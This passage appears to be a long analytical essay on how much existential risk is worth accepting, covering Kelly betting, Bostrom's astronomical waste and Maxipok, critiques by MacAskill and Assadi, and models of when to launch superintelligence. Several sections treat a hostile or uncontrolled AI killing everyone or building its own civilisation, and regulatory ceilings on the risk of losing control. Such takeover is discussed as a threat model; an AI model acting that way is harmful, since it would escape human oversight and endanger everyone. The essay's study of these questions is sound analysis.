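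Suppose there is a 90% chance that the Soviets would test anyway. An American refusal would then prevent only a tenth of the danger but require the same sacrifice, so the break-even risk would be about ten times higher. In the case of 30 wholly lost years, the limit on the horizon would rise from 10 million years to about 100 million. If the Soviets were certain to test, refusing would give no protection, so no sacrifice would be justified. An agreement not to test would restore the safe option, so negotiating one before deciding could be very valuable.

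A similar point applies to a calculation in a reader's comment on Nicholas Decker's Substack. The commenter gives building artificial general intelligence a 30% chance of ending well and a slower, safer path a 90% chance. They suppose that success on the fast path adds 300 years to a future of 10 billion years. The fast path is then worth 0.3 × (10 billion + 300), or about 3 billion years, and the safe path 9 billion. The commenter thinks the safe path would still come out ahead with numbers much more favourable to the fast one.

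On these assumptions the 300 years hardly matter, since they raise the break-even risk only from 10% to about 10.000003%. The 10% comes from the chance that the safer path ends badly, which is a permanent loss of a tenth of the expected future. So the commenter is right to refuse at a 70% risk and would be right to refuse at 15%, but at 5% the fast path would be better, even if it saved no time. The figures are only the commenter's guesses, but with figures like these an agent needs to know the risk of the slow path to within a few percentage points and can almost ignore the delay.

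### Kelly betting and the risk of ruin

The critics often argue by analogy with gambling. An agent who keeps staking everything will eventually be ruined and miss all the profitable bets that would have followed, so it is better to stake less each time. The analogy draws on a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956.

Suppose a casino pays even money on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Each dollar bet on heads returns $1.20 on average. As with the coin that paid three times the stake, a gambler who wants the highest expected winnings should bet everything every time. Butler (2019) points out that this gambler will almost certainly go broke in a long game.

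Kelly's rule instead maximises the expected logarithm of the gambler's money. Thorp (2006), who had worked out how to count cards at blackjack, learned of the rule from the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1960 and used it at the tables. If the gambler bets a fraction $f$ of their money and wins with probability $p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

The expected logarithm of wealth is highest when $p/(1+f) = (1-p)/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 2p - 1$. For the 60% coin, the gambler should therefore bet 20% of their money, which Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That's Guaranteed to Make Money* also recommends. Because the share stays the same, the gambler bets more dollars after winning and fewer after losing.

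After ten tosses, the gambler's money has multiplied as follows:

| Share staked on each toss | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 0% |
| 50% | 2.6 times | 0.7 times | 0% |
| 100% | 6.2 times | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything gives by far the highest average payoff, but all of it comes from the 0.6% of gamblers who win ten times in a row and end up with 1,024 times their money. Even staking half leaves the typical gambler poorer, despite favorable odds.

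The difference grows with the number of tosses. *The Kelly Criterion*, an introduction on a Stanford website, describes a gambler who starts with $100 and bets 300 times. Betting $1 each time brings an expected profit of $60 with almost no risk of going bust. The median gambler following Kelly's rule would end up with about $42,000. A gambler who staked everything every time would have less than one chance in 10⁶⁶ of having any money left.

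Over a long enough game, someone who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who regularly stakes a different share on the same bets. But this doesn't make their expected wealth higher. A comment on a LessWrong post, also called *The Kelly Criterion*, illustrates the difference with a coin toss that the gambler has a 0.50001 probability of winning. If utility is proportional to money, the best plan is to bet everything every time. Over ten tosses, this raises expected wealth by 0.02% but has a 99.9% chance of ruining the gambler.

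Hardly anyone would play like that, because hardly anyone values money in this way. But some goods keep their value however many you have. Imagine a town in which all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. One gold coin buys a cure for one resident, chosen at random, and the town's only benefactor has one coin. A pharmacist offers double-or-nothing bets that the benefactor has a 51% chance of winning. If the benefactor bets until they have either 1,024 coins or none, each resident's chance of survival rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 840. The thousandth cure is worth as much as the first, so the benefactor has no reason to protect the one coin.

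Expected utility theory can't determine which of these cases a given choice resembles. *On expected utility, part 2* points out that maximising expected utility keeps an agent's choices consistent but doesn't determine how much each outcome is worth to the agent. Kelly's rule suits people whose utility rises with the logarithm of their money, which makes losing everything infinitely bad for them.

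Avoiding ruin can raise expected utility in two cases. The first is when utility flattens as wealth grows, so the huge prizes of the lucky few are worth less than their size suggests. The second is when ruin would deprive the gambler of later gains that are larger than the current bet and don't depend on winning it.

The second condition is easy to misread. Ruin always ends the game, but that is no reason for caution if later bets only multiply the money the gambler still has. The average of 6.2 times the starting money after ten tosses already includes the gamblers who went broke early and missed the remaining bets. *Exploring Ergodicity in the Context of Longtermism* compares repeated gambles with the world to repeated games of Russian roulette, and attributes the bad outcome to staking everything at once and doing so repeatedly. This explains why a single player's fate differs so much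 from the average over all players, but it doesn't show that maximising that average is wrong.

A gambler who values every dollar equally can still have reason to be cautious if going broke would mean missing a later gain. Suppose someone has $100 and will get a job that pays $1,000 next week, but only if they still have $1 for the bus fare. They are offered an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. Betting the whole $100 gives an expected $720, because if they lose the bet they also lose the job. Not betting gives $1,100. The best plan is to bet $99 and keep the last dollar, for an expected $1,119.80.

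Humanity is in a similar position when it gambles for a temporary gain. Like the job, the rest of history is worth far more than the bet, and it will come whether humanity wins or loses the bet, provided that humanity survives. But the formula $gn/T$ already includes the rest of history as $T$, so an agent who lowers the acceptable risk because the future is long, and then again because extinction would be ruin, counts the same loss twice.

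With a permanent gain, the high-risk option multiplies the value of the whole future, just as a winning toss multiplies the gambler's money, and there is no separate source of value, like the gambler's job, to protect. If utility doesn't flatten as value grows, the risk of ruin is no reason to accept less than the break-even risk of $g$.

Kelly's rule can't guide humanity's choices if it is applied to the value of humanity's whole future and extinction has a value of zero. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of that value, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain could justify even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction. But every available option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of extinction, so they all have an expected logarithm of minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. Jones's models avoid this problem because they apply the logarithm to the consumption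 of living people and treat death as a finite loss.

Kelly's advice to bet a fifth also requires a stake that can be divided. Humanity can sometimes divide its stake, for instance by trying a dangerous technology somewhere so remote that a disaster couldn't spread. It can't do so when the danger is igniting the whole atmosphere. In such cases, betting less means looking for a third option, and an agent who can't find one still has to compare the risk with $gn/T$.

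## The view that existential risk should be minimised first

If the future is long enough, avoiding a temporary loss justifies almost no risk of extinction. Some altruists go further and put reducing existential risk ahead of every other way of doing good. Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for this, although it begins with numbers that seem to support acting quickly.

### What a delay costs

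In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost because humanity has not yet settled the galaxies around it. The region he considers, the Virgo Supercluster, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the region would hold 10²³ people at a time, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. If an advanced civilisation used the energy of those stars to run human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

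Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should care far more about the safety of technological development than its speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and actions today are unlikely to delay their settlement by more than years or decades. A delay would therefore lose only a tiny part of the future, while an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of it. He claims that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

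He doesn't spell out the steps, but they are short. Suppose that humanity has a probability $P$ of reaching this future if it hurries, and that the future would then last $T$ equally valuable years. Waiting $n$ years to make things safer raises the probability to $P + \delta$ but leaves only $T - n$ years. Waiting is better when

$$(P+\delta)(T-n) > PT, \quad\text{or}\quad n < \frac{\delta T}{P+\delta}$$

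Since $P + \delta$ can't exceed 1, a delay of up to $\delta T$ is always worthwhile. If $T$ is a billion years, an improvement of one percentage point justifies a delay of at least 10 million years. If humanity started with a 49% chance, the same improvement would justify a delay of up to 20 million years.

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, that each counts in full no matter how many others there are, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He thinks the conclusion would survive some weakening of these assumptions, including a little discounting. But discounting at an ordinary financial rate would overturn it. At 5% a year, a delay of just two and a half months reduces the future's value by 1%. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe, and the billion years has to be how long the future is expected to last after allowing for every later danger.

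The harm from delay also depends on why lost time can't be made up. If a civilisation that starts later also ends later, it loses only the resources that become unreachable in the meantime. Toby Ord has noted that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of it out of reach each year. At that rate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 50 million years. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Ord's work, points out that other civilisations may be expanding too. He calculates that if humanity would meet them in about a billion years, it loses roughly a millionth of the available resources each year. The same reduction in risk then justifies a delay of only 10,000 years. That is still much longer than any ordinary delay, but a collapse to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back by thousands of years.

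The argument doesn't require settling other stars. The billion billion years of life in Bostrom's 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, all take place on Earth. They amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, so reducing existential risk by even a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. (The wiki article *Astronomical waste* notes that many authors now use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all, whereas he meant the cost of delay.)

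This view requires counting people who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting standard, Bostrom writes, the six billion people alive in 2003 would lose about 40 years each if humanity went extinct. He puts this loss in the same range as the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else. If some of those people might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, they would lose far more. But they would also have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly, since they have to stay alive until it arrives. Bostrom returned to this standard in 2026.

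### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In 2003 Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later restated this advice as a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An agent who follows Maxipok takes a high-risk option only if refusing it would be even riskier, however large the gain from taking it.

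Maximising expected utility also means minimising existential risk if the future can have only two values. Suppose that every existential catastrophe is worth 0 and every other future is worth the same large amount $V$. An option with a probability $p$ of catastrophe then has an expected utility of $(1-p)V$, so the best option is the one with the lowest $p$. If refusing carries a risk $q$, then $V_S = (1-q)V$ and $V_R = V$, and the break-even risk is $q$.

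Real futures differ in many more ways than this, and Bostrom calls Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. He offers it for when people act out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that they have other moral aims. In a 2013 exchange he added that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many plausible futures lay in between, he said, people would need a more complicated calculation.

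A rough rule can still be useful, because nobody can calculate the expected value of the whole future under each option, but people can sometimes tell which option makes a catastrophe less likely. Bostrom remarked in the same exchange that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best", which helps nobody decide anything. Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to accept, since governments that could never agree on which values should shape the distant future might still agree not to end the world.

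Maxipok ranks options by their probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which is different from choosing the option with the best worst case. Extinction is possible whatever humanity does, so judging options only by their worst case would treat a 1% risk the same as a 90% risk.

### Futures between the best and the worthless

Suppose a cautious option has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and leads to a future worth 10. A riskier option has a 95% chance and leads to a future worth 100. If both futures count as OK outcomes, then under Maxipok the agent should choose the cautious option. But the cautious option has an expected utility of only 9.9, compared with 95 for the riskier one. To reach the better future, the agent should accept a risk of up to 1 − 9.9/100, or about 90%.

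The astronomical waste argument doesn't rule out cases where accepting a high existential risk is rational, because it compares existential risk only with delay, which is a temporary loss. Permanently improving the future by 1% is worth about as much as reducing existential risk by one percentage point, however long the future lasts.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) makes this objection with a case in which following Maxipok does harm. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. Maxipok recommends a strong world government, because it would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But that government would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

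To show what goes wrong, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let $P_x$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the agent takes action $x$, and let $K_x$ be the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for a baseline action. The difference in expected value between the two actions is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

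The first term is the value of changing the risk, and the second is the value of changing what happens if humanity avoids catastrophe. Maxipok is based only on the first term. With the status quo as the baseline and its future worth 100, the world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from the lower risk and loses 1 × 5 = 5 from the worse future, so it is worse than the status quo by 4.

Maxipok is reliable only if the second term is small in the decisions that matter most. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this would follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and no action could lead to any other kind of future. They call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three reasons for believing it.

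Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. They doubt that an immortal dictator would approach that path. Such a dictator might understand what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing moral arguments to keep their present aims.

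A more economic version of the argument is that people soon run out of ways to spend money on themselves, so once they were rich enough, even those with weak moral motives would devote nearly everything to moral goals. But their moral goals might be mistaken. For example, they might fill the galaxy with temples to a favourite god. And some selfish desires are hard to satisfy, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to be richer than everyone else.

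The second reason is that there may be a ceiling on how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a peaceful world of a hundred billion free and very happy people. Their intuition is that no future would be good enough to justify giving up that world for a 0.1% chance of the better future and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If the ceiling is low, most civilisations that survive might come close to it. But it can't be so low that the present world is already near it, or there would be little to gain by protecting the future.

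They also argue that the badness of suffering has no matching limit, since a future with ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad. If goodness is limited and badness isn't, a small chance of an enormous hell could outweigh every good future, and preventing extinction would then do harm in expectation. A commenter on the forum version of their argument doubts that such hells are likely, because people whose lives were worse than death could choose to end them. This objection is weaker if someone has power over them and wants them to suffer.

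The third reason is that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost any others, perhaps more than a thousand times better. If so, a civilisation that missed them would have achieved almost nothing by comparison. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the intensity of the light or sound, and pleasure may behave the same way. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided, and evidence about present human brains is of little use for judging what minds in the distant future could feel.

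Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, the future could achieve only part of its possible value, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If one group used 30% of the resources perfectly and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about 30% of its greatest possible value. Raising that group's share to 31% would add a percentage point, even if it didn't prevent any catastrophe.

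The forum commenter who doubts that vast hells are likely also argues that the differences between a vast number of groups would average out. The total would then be hard to change, so the main task would be to avoid extinction before the groups dispersed. This argument works if the groups form their values independently, but if they all inherit their values from a few founders, a small change among the founders could affect the whole average.

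Uncertainty also weakens the case for Maxipok. Someone might think Dichotomy is 80% likely and consider an action that would make the future 5% better if Dichotomy is false and change nothing if it is true. If the future is equally valuable in both cases, the action adds 1% to its expected value, about as much as removing a percentage point of risk. One could object that the best futures are far more valuable if Dichotomy is true, so that possibility should dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to less likely and more extreme hypotheses, with no obvious place to stop.

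The two-valued picture is more plausible when applied only to extinction. In his comments on Ord's work, MacAskill treats the value of the future as its duration multiplied by its average value over time. The duration may well have two likely ranges, because humanity might die out within a thousand years or, if it survives that long, last for billions. The average value could be anywhere between the best and the worst possible. Maxipok is therefore a better guide to preventing extinction than to choosing between governments.

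Its defenders can also argue that the effects of everything except catastrophe fade over time, so that after a million years nobody could tell that a war or dictatorship had happened. MacAskill and Assadi disagree because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that this defence would support maximising the chance that civilisation survives in some form, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. Under that rule, it would be a success if a hostile AI killed everyone and built a civilisation of its own.

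### When refusing is the catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt, who worked with Ord on the definition of existential catastrophe, defended Maxipok in the forum discussion. He suggested that most lock-ins that have a predictable long-term effect and move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10% as good as one without any lock-in. Such a lock-in destroys most of humanity's potential, so it already counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013.

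This changes the result of the earlier example. If a future worth 100 is within reach and the cautious option permanently limits humanity to one worth much less than half of that, the cautious option is certain to cause an existential catastrophe. Maxipok then recommends the riskier option, in agreement with expected utility. (If humanity could still reach the better future later, the cautious option would not be a catastrophe. But its expected value would then include that chance and should have been higher than 9.9 from the start.)

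The reply fails when the loss is smaller. In the table, the probabilities stay the same, but the value of the cautious option's future changes. A permanent loss of more than half of 100 counts as a catastrophe. The riskier option's expected utility is always 95.

| Value of the cautious future | Expected utility of the cautious option | Choice under Maxipok | Choice under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
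| 10 | 9.9 | Riskier | Riskier |
| 40 | 39.6 | Riskier | Riskier |
| 60 | 59.4 | Cautious | Riskier |
| 90 | 89.1 | Cautious | Riskier |
| 97 | 96.0 | Cautious | Cautious |

Maxipok gives the wrong answer for any value between 50 and about 96. Counting any loss above 4% as a catastrophe would correct these cases but cause worse mistakes elsewhere. A guaranteed future worth 95 would then count as a catastrophe, just as extinction does, so Maxipok would rank it below a gamble with a 51% chance of extinction and a 49% chance of a future worth 100. Any dividing line has this problem, because the rule ignores differences in value between futures on the same side of it. The problem is small only if few futures lie near the line, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi reject.

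Cotton-Barratt also objects to calling Maxipok false. He argues that a rule of thumb will sometimes give bad advice, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might use. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter claim, that in the highest-stakes decisions, an action that comes close to the greatest possible benefit must also come close to the greatest benefit obtainable by reducing existential risk. Finding exceptions to that claim doesn't show that people who abandoned Maxipok would choose better. MacAskill and Assadi also propose a wider priority, which covers any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This priority is harder to apply because it requires estimating many small effects on the distant future.

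Cotton-Barratt's objection matters less when someone faces a single choice like the world government and has estimates of both terms, because there is little reason to use a rule that discards one of them. If the permanent loss is 30%, the break-even formula justifies a risk of extinction of up to 30% to avoid it, while Maxipok, with the line at half, justifies no extra risk. If the permanent loss is 90%, the formula allows a risk of up to 90%, and Maxipok allows any risk short of certain catastrophe.

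Under the wide definition of existential catastrophe, minimising existential risk therefore doesn't always require caution. Suppose that a new technology has a 5% chance of causing extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100. Refusing it carries no risk of extinction but a 20% chance of permanent stagnation in a future worth 10, and otherwise also leads to a future worth 100. Someone who counts only extinction would call refusing safe. If stagnation also counts, refusing has the higher existential risk, at 20% compared with 5%. Accepting the technology also has the higher expected utility, at 95 compared with 82.

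The same definition has to apply to what happens after the technology succeeds. If humanity avoids extinction but then has a 30% chance of ending up under a permanent tyranny worth 10, the technology's total existential risk is 5% + 0.95 × 30%, or 33.5%. Its expected utility falls to about 69, below the 82 for refusing, so refusing is again the better choice. An advocate who counts stagnation but not tyranny would wrongly accept the technology. An opponent who counts tyranny but ignores stagnation would rightly refuse it, but would also refuse if the chance of tyranny were only 10%, when the technology would be the better choice, with an expected utility of about 86.

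A reader of *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their article, raises a related difficulty about AI. Stopping or slowing its development might reduce existential risk, but continuing might also reduce it if careful developers learned to make AI safe before reckless ones built a dangerous system. People on both sides could accept Maxipok completely and still disagree about which course is more likely to end in catastrophe, and therefore about what to do.

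## The view that the status quo is too dangerous to keep

Some people think that refusing a high existential risk can be more dangerous than accepting it. If ageing, disease and other disasters will kill enough people anyway, a very dangerous option can be better than the status quo.

Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence in his 2026 paper on optimal timing. Critics often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, which a person can refuse without losing anything. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient may have only months to live. The surgery might kill them, but it might also give them many more years in better health.

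The comparison fits each living person, since everyone now alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people do so every day. It fits humanity less well, because new generations replace the people who die. Bostrom uses the person-affecting standard here, and by that standard refusing to launch causes a large and permanent loss. Even someone who would take a high risk only to avoid such a loss could therefore favour a launch.

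### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument gave the 97% limit mentioned earlier. Let $L_0$ be the number of years people can expect to live without superintelligence and $L_1$ the number they can expect after a successful launch. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life in each case. If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching now is better than never launching when

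$$p < 1 - \frac{q_0L_0}{q_1L_1}$$

This is the break-even formula with years of life as the measure of utility. With $L_0$ at 40 years, it gives these limits:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If people kept a healthy young adult's death rate of 0.07% a year, they would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that there is no clinical evidence that such long lives are possible. But the acceptable risk doesn't depend much on the exact figure, since even 200 years would justify a risk of up to 80%. It depends much more on whether superintelligence would slow ageing at all, as the row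 for 60 years shows.

The 97% limit applies to the chance that everyone dies, which may differ from the chance that people lose control of the AI. Bostrom notes that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept an even higher chance of creating one. But failure could also be worse than death. If it meant a long life of misery, as bad as life after success would be good, the limit would fall to about 49%.

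### Launching later

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer technique. Similarly, people could delay launching superintelligence while researchers make it safer, although some people would die in the meantime.

Bostrom models this choice as follows. People die at a constant rate $m_0$ before the launch and at a much lower rate $m_1$ after a successful one. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, these rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400 a year. A launch today would fail with probability $p_0$, and safety research lowers this risk at a continuous rate $r$. A launch after $t$ years therefore fails with probability $P = p_0e^{-rt}$, and the number of years that a person can expect to live is

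$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,(1-P)\,\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times life expectancy afterwards.

To find the best launch date, differentiate $E(t)$ and set the result to zero. Multiplying through by $m_1e^{m_0t}$ leaves

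$$m_1 + rP = m_0(1-P)$$

The left-hand side is the benefit of waiting slightly longer, which consists of a little more life before the launch and a lower risk when it comes. The right-hand side is the cost, because some people die during the wait who would have survived the launch. Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which they should stop waiting:

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If the risk is already below $P^*$, they should launch immediately. Otherwise they should wait until it has fallen that far. (They won't keep putting off the launch when they repeat the calculation later, because the rule depends on the current risk, which falls every year.)

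Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Then $r$ is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and $P^*$ is about 19%. The risk reaches that level after 9.4 years. The effect of different delays on life expectancy looks like this:

| Delay | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 537 |
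| Never launch | – | 40 |

Being able to wait lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%, because the best alternative to launching now is launching later. The 97% limit applies only to an agent with no prospect of a safer launch, since $r$ would then be zero and the formula would give the original 97%.

The best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
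|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

When progress is fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. When it is very slow, people gain too little safety to make up for the deaths during the wait. (Bostrom lists a wait of 14.3 years, not 31, for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. This looks like a slip, since it repeats the figure for a starting risk of 80% and doesn't match his formula.)

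The assumption of a constant death rate overstates how many people would die while we wait. Each day 170,000 of the world's about eight billion people die, which amounts to 0.8% a year, while the model assumes 2.5%. The average person does have roughly 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time.

The formula for $P^*$ still holds if the death rate changes, provided that $m_0$ is the rate at launch. At 0.8% a year, people should launch at a risk of about 6%. The rate will rise as the people alive today grow older. If it reaches 1% by the launch, they should launch after about 17 years, at a risk of about 8%. A more realistic death rate nearly doubles the wait in this example and cuts the acceptable risk by more than half.

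The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. Under the original assumptions, someone with 10 years left should want a launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. It would favour a later launch if a life of about 70 years is already complete and further years add little. He rejects that view, partly because superintelligence might remove the main things that make old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness.

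### Counting the danger to humanity

Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy artificial general intelligence has almost the same structure, but counts only threats to humanity as a whole. In this model, the danger of waiting is the background risk that a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster will destroy humanity in the meantime. Deaths from old age during the wait don't count, because they don't lower humanity's chance of reaching a good future.

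Let $\delta$ be the yearly rate of such catastrophes. Humanity survives a wait of $t$ years with probability $e^{-\delta t}$. If a successful launch ends all existential risk, the probability of reaching a good future is $e^{-\delta t}(1-P)$. This is highest when

$$P^* = \frac{\delta}{\delta+r}$$

The formula is Bostrom's with $m_0$ replaced by $\delta$ and $m_1$ set to zero. According to Bostrom's description of Binder's result, at the best launch date the chance of success grows at the same proportional rate as the background danger reduces humanity's chance of survival.

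Neither author works through a 50% starting risk in this model, but the inputs from Bostrom's example can go straight into Binder's formula. The answer depends heavily on the background risk:

| What counts as the background risk | Yearly rate | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deaths, as in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Existential catastrophe, high estimate | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
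| Existential catastrophe, middle estimate | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Existential catastrophe, low estimate | 0.01% | 0.09% | 60 years |

At a background risk of 0.1% a year, an agent who cares about humanity's survival should wait about four times as long for superintelligence as one who cares only about people alive today, and should accept a twentieth as much risk. The two agents agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast it is becoming safer.

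In Binder's model, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct unless it launches superintelligence. It should therefore launch at some point, however dangerous superintelligence is, as long as success is possible. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, never launching leaves humanity with an expected 1,000 years. If success would bring a billion years, and safety research had stopped making progress, the break-even risk would be 99.9999%.

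This view depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that only superintelligence could end the background risk. Better defences against disease or a lasting peace might also end it, and humanity would then lose little by never launching superintelligence. The second is that a successful launch would end all danger. If superintelligence brought new existential risks of 0.1% a year, humanity would gain no extra time by launching it.

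Governments may also face more danger than humanity does. One that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, and would then launch once the risk of launching fell to 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire if it makes the launch safe enough for such a government but still too dangerous for humanity. Suppose the technique cuts the risk from 10% to 5%, and the government launches at once. In the model, without the technique, it would have waited about 16 months and launched at 9%. So the technique does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the later launch or made it much safer.

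### Discounting and caution about long gambles

Bostrom next adds discounting, which the earlier models leave out. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 present years, while one of 40 years counts for 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people giving full weight to what happens to them centuries from now.

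He then adds further changes one at a time. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they have modest effects on the best launch date:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With discounting, better life and diminishing utility | 8.4 years | 21% |

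Discounting delays the launch in the second row because most of the benefit comes late, while the risk of dying in a failed launch comes early. But impatient people also want the better life after the launch to start sooner, and if that life is better by a large enough margin, discounting speeds up the launch.

However, the quality of life after a successful launch has only a limited effect on how much risk is worth accepting. Even if that life were infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should wait while the risk is above 34%, as long as it is still falling by a tenth each year. Waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life by enough to outweigh the loss from the delay.

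Extra years of life may also have diminishing utility, as extra money does. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this caution by valuing a life of $x$ years at $x^{1-\gamma}$, where a higher $\gamma$ means more caution. Estimates from health economics suggest a $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26.

That is a mild form of caution. With $\gamma$ at 0.26, someone would still accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, which many people would find reckless. A person who would accept only a 10% risk for the same gain has a $\gamma$ of about 0.85. Such caution weakens the case for accepting extreme risks, but if this person believed they could go from 40 years to 1,400, they would still accept a risk of up to 42%. Health economists study choices about ordinary lifespans,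 which may be a poor guide to what people would give up for an extra thousand years.

### When to slow down

Safety research may go much faster once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into two phases. Before the system exists, researchers can work only on weaker systems and general methods. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that.

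Under the basic model's death rate, if the current risk is 20%, each month of delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Early research on the finished system could easily beat that, while research years earlier might not. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is therefore to build the system sooner than it would otherwise arrive and then pause for a few months or years before using it. In one case where it would normally arrive in five years, the best plan is to launch after only 1.3 years. (He also models safety tests, which let people decide on the date as they learn more.)

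A leading AI company might be able to pause until its rivals catch up. A government ban could last longer, but it might push AI development into military projects or less careful countries. If computers kept improving during the ban, AI could also advance dangerously fast afterward. An international agreement would avoid some of these problems, but enforcing it might require a very powerful authority, and the pause could become permanent.

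These dangers alone don't rule out a pause, because they have to be weighed against what it could achieve. Suppose a one-year pause would cut a 20% risk to 10% if it worked and raise it to 30% if it backfired. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, the pause would be worthwhile if it had less than about a 40% chance of backfiring.

All of these models need an estimate of how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling, and to delay each stage of development by no more than a year so that rivals can't overtake.

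In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so the danger must halve nearly six times. At the assumed speed of research, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the extra year gives the company 30 months. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, it is impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

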